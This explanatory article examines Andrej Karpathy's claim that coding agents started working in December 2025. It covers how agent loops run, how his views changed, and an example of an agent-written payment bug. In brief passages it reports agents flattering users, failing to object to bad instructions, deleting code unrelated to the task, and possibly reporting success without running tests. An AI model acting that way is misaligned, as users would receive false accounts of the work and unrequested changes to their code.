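# Andrej Karpathy's claim that coding agents transformed programming after December 2025

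## Who is Andrej Karpathy, and what is a coding agent?

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher. Coding agents are programs that use an AI model to write, run and correct software with little human help. On 25 February 2026, Karpathy wrote on X that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". On 20 March, he said on the podcast No Priors that he had typed hardly any code since December 2025. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the core of the post the day after it appeared, and *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported the interview.

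### Karpathy's career

Karpathy was born in Bratislava in 1986, moved to Toronto at 15, and studied computer science and physics at the University of Toronto. He took a master's degree at the University of British Columbia, then did a doctorate at Stanford from 2011 to 2015 on neural networks that handle images and language. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on examples, rather than from rules that someone wrote. He also designed Stanford's first course on deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. According to his website, enrolment grew from 150 in 2015 to 750 in 2017.

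Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, and worked there as a research scientist from 2015 to 2017. In June 2017 he became director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system, until 2022. The team labelled the data, trained the neural networks and got them running on Tesla's own chip. He returned to OpenAI in February 2023, built a new team there, and left after a year. In July 2024 he announced Eureka Labs, a company for AI-assisted education. He also kept publishing free video lectures on how language models work.

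When Karpathy made his claim about coding agents, he worked for none of the large AI companies. Ma calls him an independent researcher and the founder of Eureka Labs, and so does Kahn (2026). Kahn puts his following on X at 1.9 million and says people take almost anything he says about AI as "gospel or prophecy". That reputation explains why the post spread so widely. It is weak evidence that the post was right, but Karpathy had by then spent well over a decade writing neural network code and teaching others to write it, so he had plenty of experience to compare the agents with.

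On 19 May 2026, Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and one of the best-known coding agents. Fortune (2026) reported that he started that week on the pretraining team. Pretraining is the huge first stage of training, which gives a model most of its general knowledge. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, his job included helping to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. The February post and the March interview came before he joined Anthropic, but anything he has said about coding agents since then comes from an employee of a company that sells one. In July, X users noticed that he had removed Anthropic from his profile and guessed that he had left. He denied having left on 26 July, according to *社交媒体删除Anthropic工作简介引发离职猜测，卡帕西回应* (于, 2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng.

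### Three ways to program with a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text and code to produce more of both in response to input. Its input and output consist of tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and AI companies measure the use of their models in tokens. On its own, an LLM can only turn one sequence of tokens into another, so it cannot open a file or start a program. Programmers have worked around this limit in three ways, and Karpathy's claim concerns only the third.

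The simplest AI coding tool is autocomplete. As the programmer types, a model suggests how to finish the line or what the next few lines might be. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it. They still decide what to build, which file to work in and what comes next, and a bad suggestion wastes a second or two.

With a chatbot, the programmer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back code, perhaps a whole function. The programmer then has to paste the code into the right file, run it, and copy any error message back into the chat to ask again. Outcome School's *How does Claude Code work?* describes a person in the middle who copies and pastes everything between the chatbot and the computer. Even a very good model has no information about the project beyond what that person pastes in.

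A coding agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit code, run programs and act on the results until a task is done. The programmer states the task and can then leave the agent alone for minutes or hours. The harness is the program around the model that makes this possible by supplying its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. When programmers worked with an LLM through chat, they in effect did the harness's job themselves.

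Three products come up often in discussions of Karpathy's claim. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands), in a desktop app, in code editors and on the web. Codex is OpenAI's name for a family of coding agents that share one harness and run in the terminal, in an editor or on OpenAI's servers. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can use models from several companies.

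People use the word "agent" somewhat loosely. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of how OpenAI's product works, uses it for the harness alone, while most people, including Karpathy, mean the model and the harness together. This matters for a claim that agents suddenly began to work, because either a better model or a better harness can produce that result.

### One bug fix, step by step

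Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but its website charges shipping on an order of exactly $50. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a folder containing the project's files and a record of every past change to them. The repository also holds tests, which are small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. A programmer starts a coding agent in that folder and types, "Orders of exactly $50 should ship free. Fix this and run the tests."

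1. Reading the request. The harness builds the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, this contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's own sentence. The harness sends all of it to the model. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools.

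2. Searching the files. That request is to search the repository for the word "shipping". The harness runs the search on the programmer's computer, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again. The model picks a likely file out of the results and asks to read it, and the harness adds the contents of that file too.

3. Editing. One line in the file makes shipping free if the total is greater than 50. The model writes a replacement in which the total has to be greater than or equal to 50. The harness checks whether it has permission to change files, asks the programmer if it does not, and writes the new line to disk. Claude Code saves a copy of the file first, so that the programmer can go back, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

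4. Running the tests. The model asks for the command that runs them. The harness runs it and captures whatever the tests print.

5. Reading the failure. One test has failed. It places a $50 order and checks that the website and the emailed invoice charge the same shipping, and now the website charges nothing and the invoice charges $5. (Before the edit both were wrong in the same way, so the test passed.) The harness only passes on the text of the failure message. Working out the cause falls to the model, which asks to see the code for the invoice.

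6. Editing again. The invoice code turns out to contain its own copy of the shipping rule. The model could correct that copy, or it could delete it and make the invoice use the website's calculation. Most programmers would prefer the deletion, since it leaves a single rule to maintain, but the tests pass either way. The harness writes whichever edit the model produces and runs the tests again when the model asks.

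7. Reporting. The tests pass, and the model writes an ordinary message saying what it changed. Because this message contains no request for a tool, the harness displays it and waits for the programmer.

Real sessions follow much the same pattern, with more steps. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent works on a bug in a login module by reading several files, running the tests, editing the code, testing again, fixing a problem flagged by a style checker and testing once more. The article says the harness determines when the loop is done. Bolin explains more precisely that the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and produces a message for the user.

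The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the work is finished, even if it isn't. If the model in the shop example had skipped the tests and reported success after its first edit, the harness would have displayed that report in the same way, and customers would have received invoices with the wrong total. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a similar stopping rule, in which Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, and the person is then responsible for checking the work.

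### Why long tasks are hard

The shop example takes perhaps ten passes through the loop. Bolin mentions that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, and runs that long create two problems that barely affect autocomplete.

One is memory, because the model retains nothing between calls. Codex therefore sends the entire history again at every step: the request, the files, the test results and the model's own earlier output. If each step adds k tokens, then n steps send about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per step, the hundredth prompt is about 100,000 tokens long, and the hundred prompts together come to just over five million. Bolin acknowledges that this growth is quadratic. OpenAI reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the work of running the model grows roughly linearly.

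Reusing computation does not shorten the prompt, and every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. The limit covers the instructions, the files and the earlier steps, as well as the tokens the model is about to write. When a session nears the limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a condensed version and continue. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of every session. For example, a programmer who never wants the agent to touch the payments folder could put that rule in the file.

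The other difficulty is that errors accumulate. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 78% of the time. This calculation underestimates how often real agents succeed, since a failed test gives the model a chance to repair its mistake, as happened with the invoice. But it suggests how a modest improvement in a model could feel to users like the difference between a tool that fails and one that works. It doesn't show how much the models of late 2025 actually improved.

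### Permissions and review

An agent that can run any command the programmer can run can also do damage, so harnesses let the user choose how much to allow. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and each command. In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes changes without making them. In auto mode, a second program, called a classifier, screens most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Recent versions start in auto mode when opened in a terminal, so users no longer approve each step by default. The saved copies of files can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that they cannot reverse what an agent does to a remote database or a live website.

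On most professional projects, an agent's work must also pass code review, a practice older than AI, before it reaches the people who use the software. A programmer who is satisfied with a change makes a commit, a saved set of changes that enters the repository's record with a note explaining them. The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the commit into the main version of the project and lets colleagues discuss it. In code review, a colleague reads the proposed change and checks that it does what its author intended, that it opens no security hole and that other people will be able to maintain it.

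Agents can make commits and open pull requests themselves, and programmers often ask them to. In the shop example, a human reviewer would see two short edits and might ask whether there is a third copy of the shipping rule that no test covers, perhaps in the refund code. That review takes a few minutes. But an agent can also change several thousand lines in an afternoon, and reading those carefully takes much longer than asking for them.

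## What exactly did Karpathy say?

Karpathy made his claim in three posts on X and a podcast interview, all within twelve weeks. On 26 December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. On 26 January 2026 he published long notes on coding with Claude. On 25 February he wrote that agents "basically work since" December, and his No Priors interview followed on 20 March. He sounded surer each time but kept adding reservations, and a few of his numbers are hard to reconcile with his best-known statements.

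### The posts of December and January

On 26 December, Karpathy posted, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" (*The guy who coined 'vibe coding' now says he's never felt more behind as a programmer*). *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (Weichart, 2026) quotes more of the post. Karpathy wrote that programmers themselves were contributing less and less of the code. He felt he could be "10X more powerful" if he properly combined the tools of roughly the past year, and he blamed his failure to do so on a "skill issue". He listed more than a dozen things to master, including subagents (agents that another agent starts for part of a job), permissions, hooks and slash commands. Business Today (2025) reported that he likened the tools to alien technology with "no manual".

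At this point he was talking about a year of new tools. A month later, in his notes of 26 January, he dated the change to December itself. The user bigwheels (2026) linked to those notes on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and the thread drew more than 800 comments.

The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported that Karpathy wrote in the January notes that LLM agents, especially Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. In October, he had told an interviewer that agents "just don't work". In the notes, he called the switch to agents, which had happened within weeks, the biggest change to his basic coding workflow in about two decades. *Claude Code #4*, a newsletter post from February, quotes his guess that something similar was happening to "well into double digit percent of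 engineers", while public awareness was in the low single digits.

The agents' stamina impressed him most. An agent could keep working on a hard problem for half an hour, long after a person would have put it off to another day, and then solve it. He also found programming more fun, because agents took over the drudgery. He expected others to feel differently, and thought agents would divide engineers who mainly liked writing code from those who mainly liked building things.

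According to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a close paraphrase of the notes, Karpathy felt much faster at the work he had already planned to do but did not know how to measure the "speedup". The main effect was that he did more things. He could write programs that had not been worth the effort before, and he could work on code that he had previously lacked the knowledge to touch. This makes his experience hard to compare with productivity studies. An experiment that times programmers on a fixed set of tasks would leave out the extra projects. But counting the hours a project would once have taken exaggerates the gain if the programmer never thought it worth that much time.

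### The post of 25 February and the camera dashboard

Karpathy's best-known post dates from 25 February, though people often place it in early March. Willison quoted it on 26 February, which rules out a March date. The confusion is understandable because NewsX reported the post as recent in an article that also quotes his posts from 5 and 6 March.

Karpathy began by writing that it was hard to communicate how much programming had changed in two months, and that the change had come "specifically this last December" rather than gradually. He wrote that the models had improved in quality, long-term coherence and tenacity. Coherence means that an agent's fortieth step in a task is still consistent with its first, and tenacity means that it keeps trying when something fails. People had typed code into editors since computers were invented, he wrote, and "that era is over". Programmers now started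 agents, he wrote, gave them tasks in English, and managed and reviewed several in parallel.

His example came from the weekend before. He wanted a dashboard that would analyse video from his home cameras, running on his DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work. He gave a coding agent the machine's local network address, his username and password, and a short paragraph of instructions, which gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) reproduces. They amount to this:

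1. Log in and set up SSH keys, which let one computer log in to another without a password.
2. Install vLLM, a free program for running language models as a service.
3. Download Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can interpret images and video, and benchmark it.
4. Set up an endpoint, an address to which other programs can send video for the model to analyse.
5. Build a basic web page as the dashboard.
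6. Test everything.
7. Set the system up with systemd, the part of Linux that starts programs when the computer boots and can restart them after a crash.
8. Save notes for the agent's own later use, and write Karpathy a report.

The agent worked for about 30 minutes. It ran into several problems, looked up solutions online, tried different approaches, debugged the results and came back with the report. "It was all hands-free," Karpathy wrote. He estimated that three months earlier, the same job would have taken him a whole weekend.

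If a weekend means ten hours at the keyboard, the agent was twenty times as fast. That result is striking, and hard to explain if the tool doesn't work. But it comes from a single job, and the weekend is Karpathy's guess about work he never did by hand. The job also suited an agent unusually well, with advantages that a change to a bank's payment system would lack. Much of it was installing and connecting existing programs, where people lose hours to error messages already explained online. Most steps either work or visibly fail, so the agent could check its own progress. And the dashboard was for Karpathy's own home, so no colleague had to approve the code and no customer would suffer if it broke.

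The instructions also reflect a good deal of expertise, which gu-log understates by describing them as one English sentence. Karpathy chose the model, the program to run it and the way to keep it running. Someone who had never heard of vLLM or systemd could still have asked for a camera dashboard, but would have left those choices to the agent and had trouble judging them.

### From 80% by agent to hardly a typed line

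In the January notes, as Peerlist quotes them, Karpathy put his coding at about 80% "manual+autocomplete" and 20% agents in November, and 80% agents and 20% "edits+touchups" in December. Since he was using autocomplete in November, a model was already suggesting some of the code he counted as his own. By December, he had gone from accepting a model's suggestions a few lines at a time to handing over whole tasks.

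In the No Priors interview of 20 March, Karpathy told the host, Sarah Guo, that "something flipped" in December and that he now delegated a lot more than 80%. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he continued, "I don't think I've typed like a line of code probably since December."

The step from "80% delegated" to "no line typed" may be smaller than it looks, because a programmer can make it by dictating corrections instead of typing them, even if the agent is no better than before. Suppose a new feature takes 1,000 lines of code. If the agent writes 800 and the programmer types the other 200, the agent's share is 80%. If the agent writes all 1,000 and the programmer reads them, rejects 200 and explains in English how to redo them, the agent's share is 100%, but the programmer has made much the same decisions and perhaps spent just as long.

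Programmers who have stopped typing code may still read every line their agents write, or they may read none. Karpathy said on the podcast that programmers should review agents' work as best they can, "depending on how much you care about that code", so his own checking presumably varied.

The March remark also doesn't quite match the January notes. In those, he described working with a few Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and an IDE (integrated development environment, a code editor with tools for running and debugging programs) on the right, where he viewed the code and made "manual edits". So he was apparently still typing some code in late January. His "I don't think" and "probably" in March suggest that he was speaking loosely, and the difference is only a few weeks. Still, "hardly a line in recent months" would be a safer summary than "not a line since December".

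All these figures are impressions. Karpathy did not say whether the 80% referred to lines, hours or tasks, and the three can differ a lot. An agent might write nearly all the lines in an hour, and the programmer might then spend the rest of the day checking them.

### What he thought agents still did badly

gu-log, whose commentary comes from an AI agent called Clawd, praised the February post for its "zero qualifiers". This is wrong. The sentence with the famous claim opens with "There are a number of asterisks", and its next words include "imo", short for "in my opinion".

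Karpathy listed the coding agents' faults most fully in his January notes. He thought that talk of no longer needing an IDE and of "agent swarms" went too far for the time being, and that anyone with code they cared about should watch the models "like a hawk". In a passage that a commenter copied into the Hacker News thread started by bigwheels, he wrote that the models' mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to "subtle conceptual errors" of the kind a hasty junior developer might make.

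This is progress, but conceptual errors are harder to detect than syntax errors. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the programming language and usually stops the program from running, so an agent can see it and fix it. A program with a conceptual error can run and pass its tests while doing the wrong thing.

Karpathy wrote that the models' most common fault was making assumptions on the user's behalf and carrying on without checking them. In the online shop example, an agent might assume that an order qualifies for free shipping if it comes to $50 before discounts, when the owner meant after discounts. If no test covers a discounted order, the tests won't catch the mistake. Karpathy added that the models did not ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or lay out the trade-offs between solutions. He also said they objected too rarely to bad instructions and were still a little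 too eager to please.

He also complained that agents overcomplicated code and left unused code behind. They might produce 1,000 lines of inefficient, brittle code, then agree and immediately cut it to 100 when he asked whether a simpler approach would do. Sometimes they changed or deleted comments and code that had nothing to do with the task. He had tried to prevent all this with standing instructions to Claude Code, but the faults persisted. The 1,000-line case illustrates why he wanted an expert in charge, since the agent could write the short version but did so only because someone recognised that the long one was unnecessary.

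Karpathy was also uneasy about his own role. He noticed that his ability to write code by hand was slowly declining, though he thought he could still review code well, since reading and writing it are separate skills. He welcomed the term "comprehension debt" for code that accumulates faster than anyone understands it. When a model seemed to get something right on the first try, he found it "so very tempting to just move on", according to *Claude Code #4*.

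Karpathy predicted a "slopacolypse" in 2026, a flood of low-quality material on GitHub (the largest site for sharing code), on social media and in research papers. The Decoder reported that much of the code would be "almost right, but not quite". He also expected a lot of "AI hype productivity theater" alongside real improvements. He still called the change a huge net improvement and found it hard to imagine going back.

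In February, Karpathy said agents still needed "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas", according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He said they worked best on well-specified tasks with testable results. When someone asked how beginners would fare, he replied that people go faster if they understand what the AI is doing for them: "It's not magic, it's delegation." When a developer wondered whether a few "prompters" would replace teams of hundreds, he answered that deep technical expertise might matter even more than before.

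Just over three weeks later, he said on No Priors that using an agent felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student who had programmed all their life and to a 10-year-old at the same time. He called this "jaggedness". Agents still frustrated him "all the time" because they sometimes returned something totally wrong and then went round in circles. He added that people who pushed too far ahead of what the tools could do would end up with something "net not useful".

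Karpathy's testimony is harder to weigh because, in December and again in March, he tended to put failures down to a "skill issue", meaning that the agent could have done the job if he had instructed it better. This is sometimes true, but if every failure is blamed on the user, no experience could show that agents don't work. On the podcast, he did leave open the possibility that the technology was at fault, saying that either it "doesn't fully work" or people hadn't yet worked out how to use it.

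### Four claims that can come apart

Karpathy made at least four claims that rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

One claim is that coding agents crossed a threshold in December 2025. This is a claim about technology that can be tested by measuring the models released before and after that date. Karpathy's January wording, a "threshold of coherence", is more careful than his February line that agents "basically didn't work" before December. He estimated that agents were already doing a fifth of his coding in November, so they can only have "not worked" by a demanding standard, such as finishing a long job without help. Because errors accumulate over long tasks, gradual improvement in the models could also have produced such a threshold.

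Karpathy also said that he no longer types code himself. Apart from the quibble about January, there is little reason to doubt him. But he was far from a typical programmer. He worked mostly on his own projects, had no employer's old code to maintain, and followed new tools obsessively. Guo recalled him telling her that he had to do this for 16 hours a day.

He went much further when he told Guo that if you find a random software engineer at their desk, "their default workflow of building software is completely different as of December". In January he had put the share of engineers going through something like his own change at "well into double digit percent". If that meant 30%, a random engineer would most likely not have changed. Perhaps agents spread very quickly in the eight weeks between the two statements, or perhaps he was generalising from the people around him and on X. He cited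 no survey either time, and his own experience supports this claim the least of the four.

The last claim is that "this is nowhere near 'business as usual' time in software", as he put it in February. This is too vague to test. It could refer to how much software people produce, how good it is, how companies organise the work or how many programmers they employ, and agents could transform one of these while barely affecting another. In January, Karpathy thought that the models' intelligence was well ahead of the tools, company processes and habits needed to use it. If so, most workplaces should have changed more slowly than the models did, which doesn't fit well with his description of a random engineer whose working day was already completely different.

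## How did his view change between vibe coding and agentic engineering?

In February 2025, Karpathy was letting an LLM write programs for fun, without reading the code, on projects that didn't matter much. In October he said agents had been no help with code he cared about. He says they began to work in December, and by February 2026 he was describing their use as a kind of engineering.

### A name for not reading the code

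On 2 February 2025, Karpathy described on X a way of programming he called "vibe coding", in which he would "forget that the code even exists". He dictated requests to Composer, the part of Cursor that edits code on request, and barely touched the keyboard. He was too lazy to look for the right line, so he asked for even trivial changes, such as halving the padding on a sidebar. He accepted every change without reading the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. He pasted error messages back in without comment, and that usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) quotes the whole post but dates it to 6 February.

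Karpathy thought vibe coding was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", and he admitted that the code grew beyond what he could easily follow. *Semantic Diffusion* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his March reply to Willison, in which he said that he rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code.

For code he cared about professionally, he had a slower routine, which Grady (2025) copied from X that spring in *Coding with LLMs*. He put all the relevant files into the prompt, described one small change, and asked for a few approaches with their pros and cons, because the model's judgement was "not always great". Then he chose one and asked for draft code. So he used LLMs both carefully and carelessly almost from the start, though he gave a catchy name, "vibe coding", only to the careless approach.

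The term "vibe coding" spread quickly and soon lost its narrow meaning. Within six weeks the *New York Times*, *Ars Technica* and the *Guardian* had covered it, and Willison was complaining that people applied it to anything written with AI. He used it to mean building software with an LLM without reviewing the code. If a programmer had reviewed and tested the code and could explain it to someone else, he considered that ordinary software development, even if an LLM had written the code.

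He lost that argument. In May, Willison (2025) pointed out in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means* that two forthcoming books had the phrase in their titles, one of them subtitled "Building Production-Grade Software". Later in the year, Collins made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year, defining it as software development that "turns natural language into computer code using AI" (Associated Press, *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary*). That definition leaves out the part about ignoring the code, so it would cover a bank's programmer who checks every line an agent writes.

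Karpathy also came to use "vibe coding" loosely. In October 2025 he used it to mean asking a model to implement something and then letting the model do it, and added, "That's the agents."

### Nanochat and the "decade of agents"

That remark comes from an interview he gave just after releasing nanochat, a small, complete set of programs for building a chatbot like ChatGPT, with about 8,000 lines of code. When someone on X asked how much of it he had written by hand, Karpathy replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", according to a copy of the exchange on Hacker News. He suspected that the code was too unlike the models' training data.

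In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy for an example, and he gave one from nanochat. Nanochat trains its model on eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks. Each chip processes different text and calculates its own gradients, the adjustments to the model's numbers that would reduce its errors. The chips have to combine their gradients before they update the model, or they would end up with eight different models. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has a standard wrapper for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy didn't need it, so he wrote his own routine in the part of the program that applies the updates. The agents kept trying to get him to use the standard wrapper.

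Karpathy complained that the models kept mistaking his code for "normal code" because they had seen so much of it. They added error handling he didn't want, called outdated functions and made everything longer. He also found it annoying to type out requests in English, since it was quicker to go to the right place in the file, type a few letters and let autocomplete complete the code.

Agents did help him with two parts of nanochat. One was the code that generates a report, which was fairly standard and not critical. The other was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. He was rewriting it in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well, but he already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to compare the two. So even in October he thought agents were useful for common code and for work he could check easily.

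Patel also asked why Karpathy spoke of a "decade of agents" when others in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy said he used Claude and Codex daily and found them "extremely impressive", but by an agent he meant something like an employee or intern a company would hire. Nobody would yet give agents an employee's job, he said, because "they just don't work". They lacked intelligence, couldn't operate a computer the way a person does, and had no continual learning, so nobody could tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He thought these problems would take about ten years to solve, an estimate he based on a feeling from roughly 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail.

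### Was early 2026 a reversal?

Karpathy was talking about artificial employees when he said in October that "they just don't work", and about programs that write code when he said in February that they "basically work since" December. Press coverage makes it easy to mistake the two remarks for a complete reversal in four months, since Fortune (2025) reported that he had reserved his strongest criticism for agents.

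Two bloggers noticed Karpathy's unusual definition of an agent at the time. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, agreed that agents able to replace a human worker wouldn't arrive in 2025, but said that coding agents that were really good at running tools in a loop were "here already". Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, suspected that Karpathy would count an AI as an agent only if it was more or less an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Karpathy defines AGI as a system that does any economically valuable task at least as well as people do. Zvi thought ten years was slow even for AGI, and an "eternity" for anything less.

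Karpathy quickly changed his mind about coding agents. In October he called autocomplete his "sweet spot", used agents only for certain kinds of code, and found it too much trouble to type requests in English. He estimated that by December agents were doing 80% of his coding, and in January he wrote in *LLM Coding Notes* (Karpathy, 2026) that he was "mostly programming in English now". He had also told Patel that the industry was pretending its agents were amazing when they produced "slop". He still expected plenty of slop in 2026, but no longer thought that agents were a net loss on serious work.

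The success of coding agents doesn't refute Karpathy's forecast that artificial employees would take a decade, because an agent can build a camera dashboard in half an hour and still be unable to learn a job over several months. But if he misjudged by a wide margin how soon agents would be useful in his own field, his estimate of how long the harder problems will take deserves less trust.

His language about interns shifted too. In October he said that nobody would hire an LLM as an intern. In April 2026 he spoke at AI Ascent, a San Francisco event that drew more than 150 founders and researchers, according to *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) by Sequoia, the venture capital firm that hosts it. There he described agents as "kind of like these intern entities". He meant interns with excellent recall who still needed someone to supply the taste and judgement. That was a higher rating than he gave in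 October, but well short of the employee he had described to Patel.

His two best-known examples also make the change look bigger than it was. Nanochat was unusual code in which everything had to be "very precisely arranged", while the camera dashboard of February 2026 was mostly routine work. The October agents might have handled the dashboard reasonably well, and the February agents might still have written nanochat badly, so a fair test would give both the same job.

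Karpathy never reported such a test, but he tried the newer agents on difficult code of his own, with less success. *Karpathy's Honest Take* (gu-log, 10 February 2026) is subtitled "AI Agents Still Can't Optimize My Code". Within weeks, though, he had an agent improving a model's training code by trial and error, in a project he called autoresearch. At AI Ascent, Karpathy said he had repeatedly asked an LLM to simplify microGPT, his attempt to train a language model with as little code as possible. "They can't do it," he said, and compared the experience to pulling teeth. In October he had complained that agents bloated code he wanted short and unconventional, and he still had that complaint after the December models.

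In October, Patel asked Karpathy whether AI might soon speed up AI research. Karpathy replied that models were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, which AI research requires, and that this was one reason he expected progress to take longer than many others did. Seven months later he took a job at Anthropic that included trying to use AI to speed up AI research, so he evidently thought by then that the attempt was worth making.

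### From vibe coding to engineering

Karpathy proposed the term "agentic engineering" on 4 February 2026, in a post for the first anniversary of vibe coding. gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces the post in full. He wrote that LLMs had been so limited a year earlier that people used vibe coding mostly for fun, on demos and throwaway projects, and "it almost worked". Now, he wrote, programming through agents was "increasingly becoming a default workflow for professionals", who watched the results more closely and wanted the speed of agents "without any compromise on the quality of the software".

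He called the work "agentic" because "99% of the time" programmers were directing and supervising agents instead of writing code themselves. He called it "engineering" because doing this well took expertise that people could learn and improve. The 99% is best read as emphasis, since he cited no figures for it.

*What is agentic engineering?*, an IBM guide (Gutowska, 2026), credits Karpathy with coining the term. Karpathy wrote only that many people had tried to find a better name and that this was his "current favorite". Osmani (2026) used the same name in *Agentic Engineering*, an article dated the same day. He complained that people used "vibe coding" for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human supervision, and that the confusion was doing real damage. The name caught on fast, and Willison (2026) noted the release of GLM-5, a very large open model, under the title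 "From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering".

At AI Ascent, Karpathy said that vibe coding raised the floor, because anyone could now make software. Agentic engineering was about working faster while preserving the quality of professional software. Programmers were still responsible for their software, and were "not allowed to introduce vulnerabilities" just because an agent had written the code. He also thought agentic engineering had a very high ceiling and that the people who were best at it gained much more than a factor of ten, though this was his impression and he gave no measurements.

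Preserving quality is the more demanding half of Karpathy's definition of agentic engineering. People often leave it out when they shorten the contrast to "vibe coding raises the floor, agentic engineering raises the ceiling". A team that ships ten times as many features with twice as many security holes per feature isn't practising agentic engineering as he defined it.

The fullest list of the engineer's duties comes from his blog, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). An LLM wrote this summary from the talk and his recent posts, and Karpathy says he read it over and found no glaring mistakes. It gives the engineer these duties:

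- design the specification, a detailed description of what the software must do
- supervise the agents' plans
- inspect the diffs
- write tests
- create evaluation loops, which measure results repeatedly so that agents can improve on them
- manage what the agents have permission to do
- isolate worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project, so that agents don't overwrite each other's changes
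- preserve quality

On stage he was less specific, and talked mainly about the specification, taste, judgement and oversight. He wanted programmers to work out a very detailed specification with the agent, perhaps as the software's documentation, and then leave the remaining details to the agent. For example, he no longer remembered which libraries call a certain setting "keepdims" and which "keep_dim", because agents can supply the right name. But he still needed to know whether an operation copies a large block of numbers in memory or only reads the same block in a different way, since needless copying slows a program.

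He also suggested that employers could hire for these skills by asking a candidate to build a secure copy of Twitter with agents, rather than solve small puzzles. The employer would then have ten Codex agents try to break into the copy.

Karpathy called the rising floor "amazing, incredible" in the talk and said of his own side projects since December, "I'm just vibe coding all the time." Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering* therefore got the talk wrong. The LLM that cleaned up the transcript for Karpathy's blog changed the second quote to "I was coding all the time", which matters because the talk was about the difference between vibe coding and engineering.

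Karpathy told the audience that in December the code "just came out fine", that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it, and that he trusted the system more and more until he was vibe coding. Someone who has stopped checking will notice the bugs that break a program, but few of the others. His side projects are therefore good evidence that agents could produce programs that ran and did roughly what he wanted, but much weaker evidence of whether agents could meet the standard he set for professionals. When he did look at the code, he said, it sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack", because it was bloated, repetitive and brittle even though it worked.

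### The MenuGen payment bug

Karpathy illustrates why agents need supervision with MenuGen, an app he had vibe-coded. Users upload a photo of a restaurant menu, and the app shows pictures of the dishes. They sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, an online payment processor. The agent wrote code that added purchased credits to the account whose Google email address matched the one given to Stripe.

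This looks sensible because Google and Stripe both supply an email address, an address normally belongs to one person, and many customers use the same one everywhere. A developer who tests the app with a single address will see the payment go through and the credits appear. If the agent writes an automated test, the made-up customer may well have only one address too, in which case the test will pass.

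Suppose Ana signs in to MenuGen with her personal Gmail account but gives Stripe her work address because she wants the receipt there. Stripe charges her card and notifies the app that someone with the work address has paid for ten credits. The app finds no account under that address, so Ana receives nothing. If she had entered her husband's address and he also used MenuGen, he would have received her credits. The code runs as the agent wrote it, but it relies on the mistaken assumption that the two addresses are the same.

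The solution is a persistent user ID, a unique code that the app gives each account when it is created and never changes. If Ana is user 4821, the app attaches "4821" to her purchase when it sends her to Stripe. Stripe returns the number with its confirmation, and the app adds the credits to account 4821. Ana can change her email addresses without affecting this process.

An experienced programmer would probably have insisted on this before any code was written, which is why Karpathy wants people to control the specification. A one-sentence requirement that every purchase be tied to a unique user ID would have ruled out the agent's design. A reviewer reading the diff might also have caught the problem, but only by asking whether the two addresses could differ.

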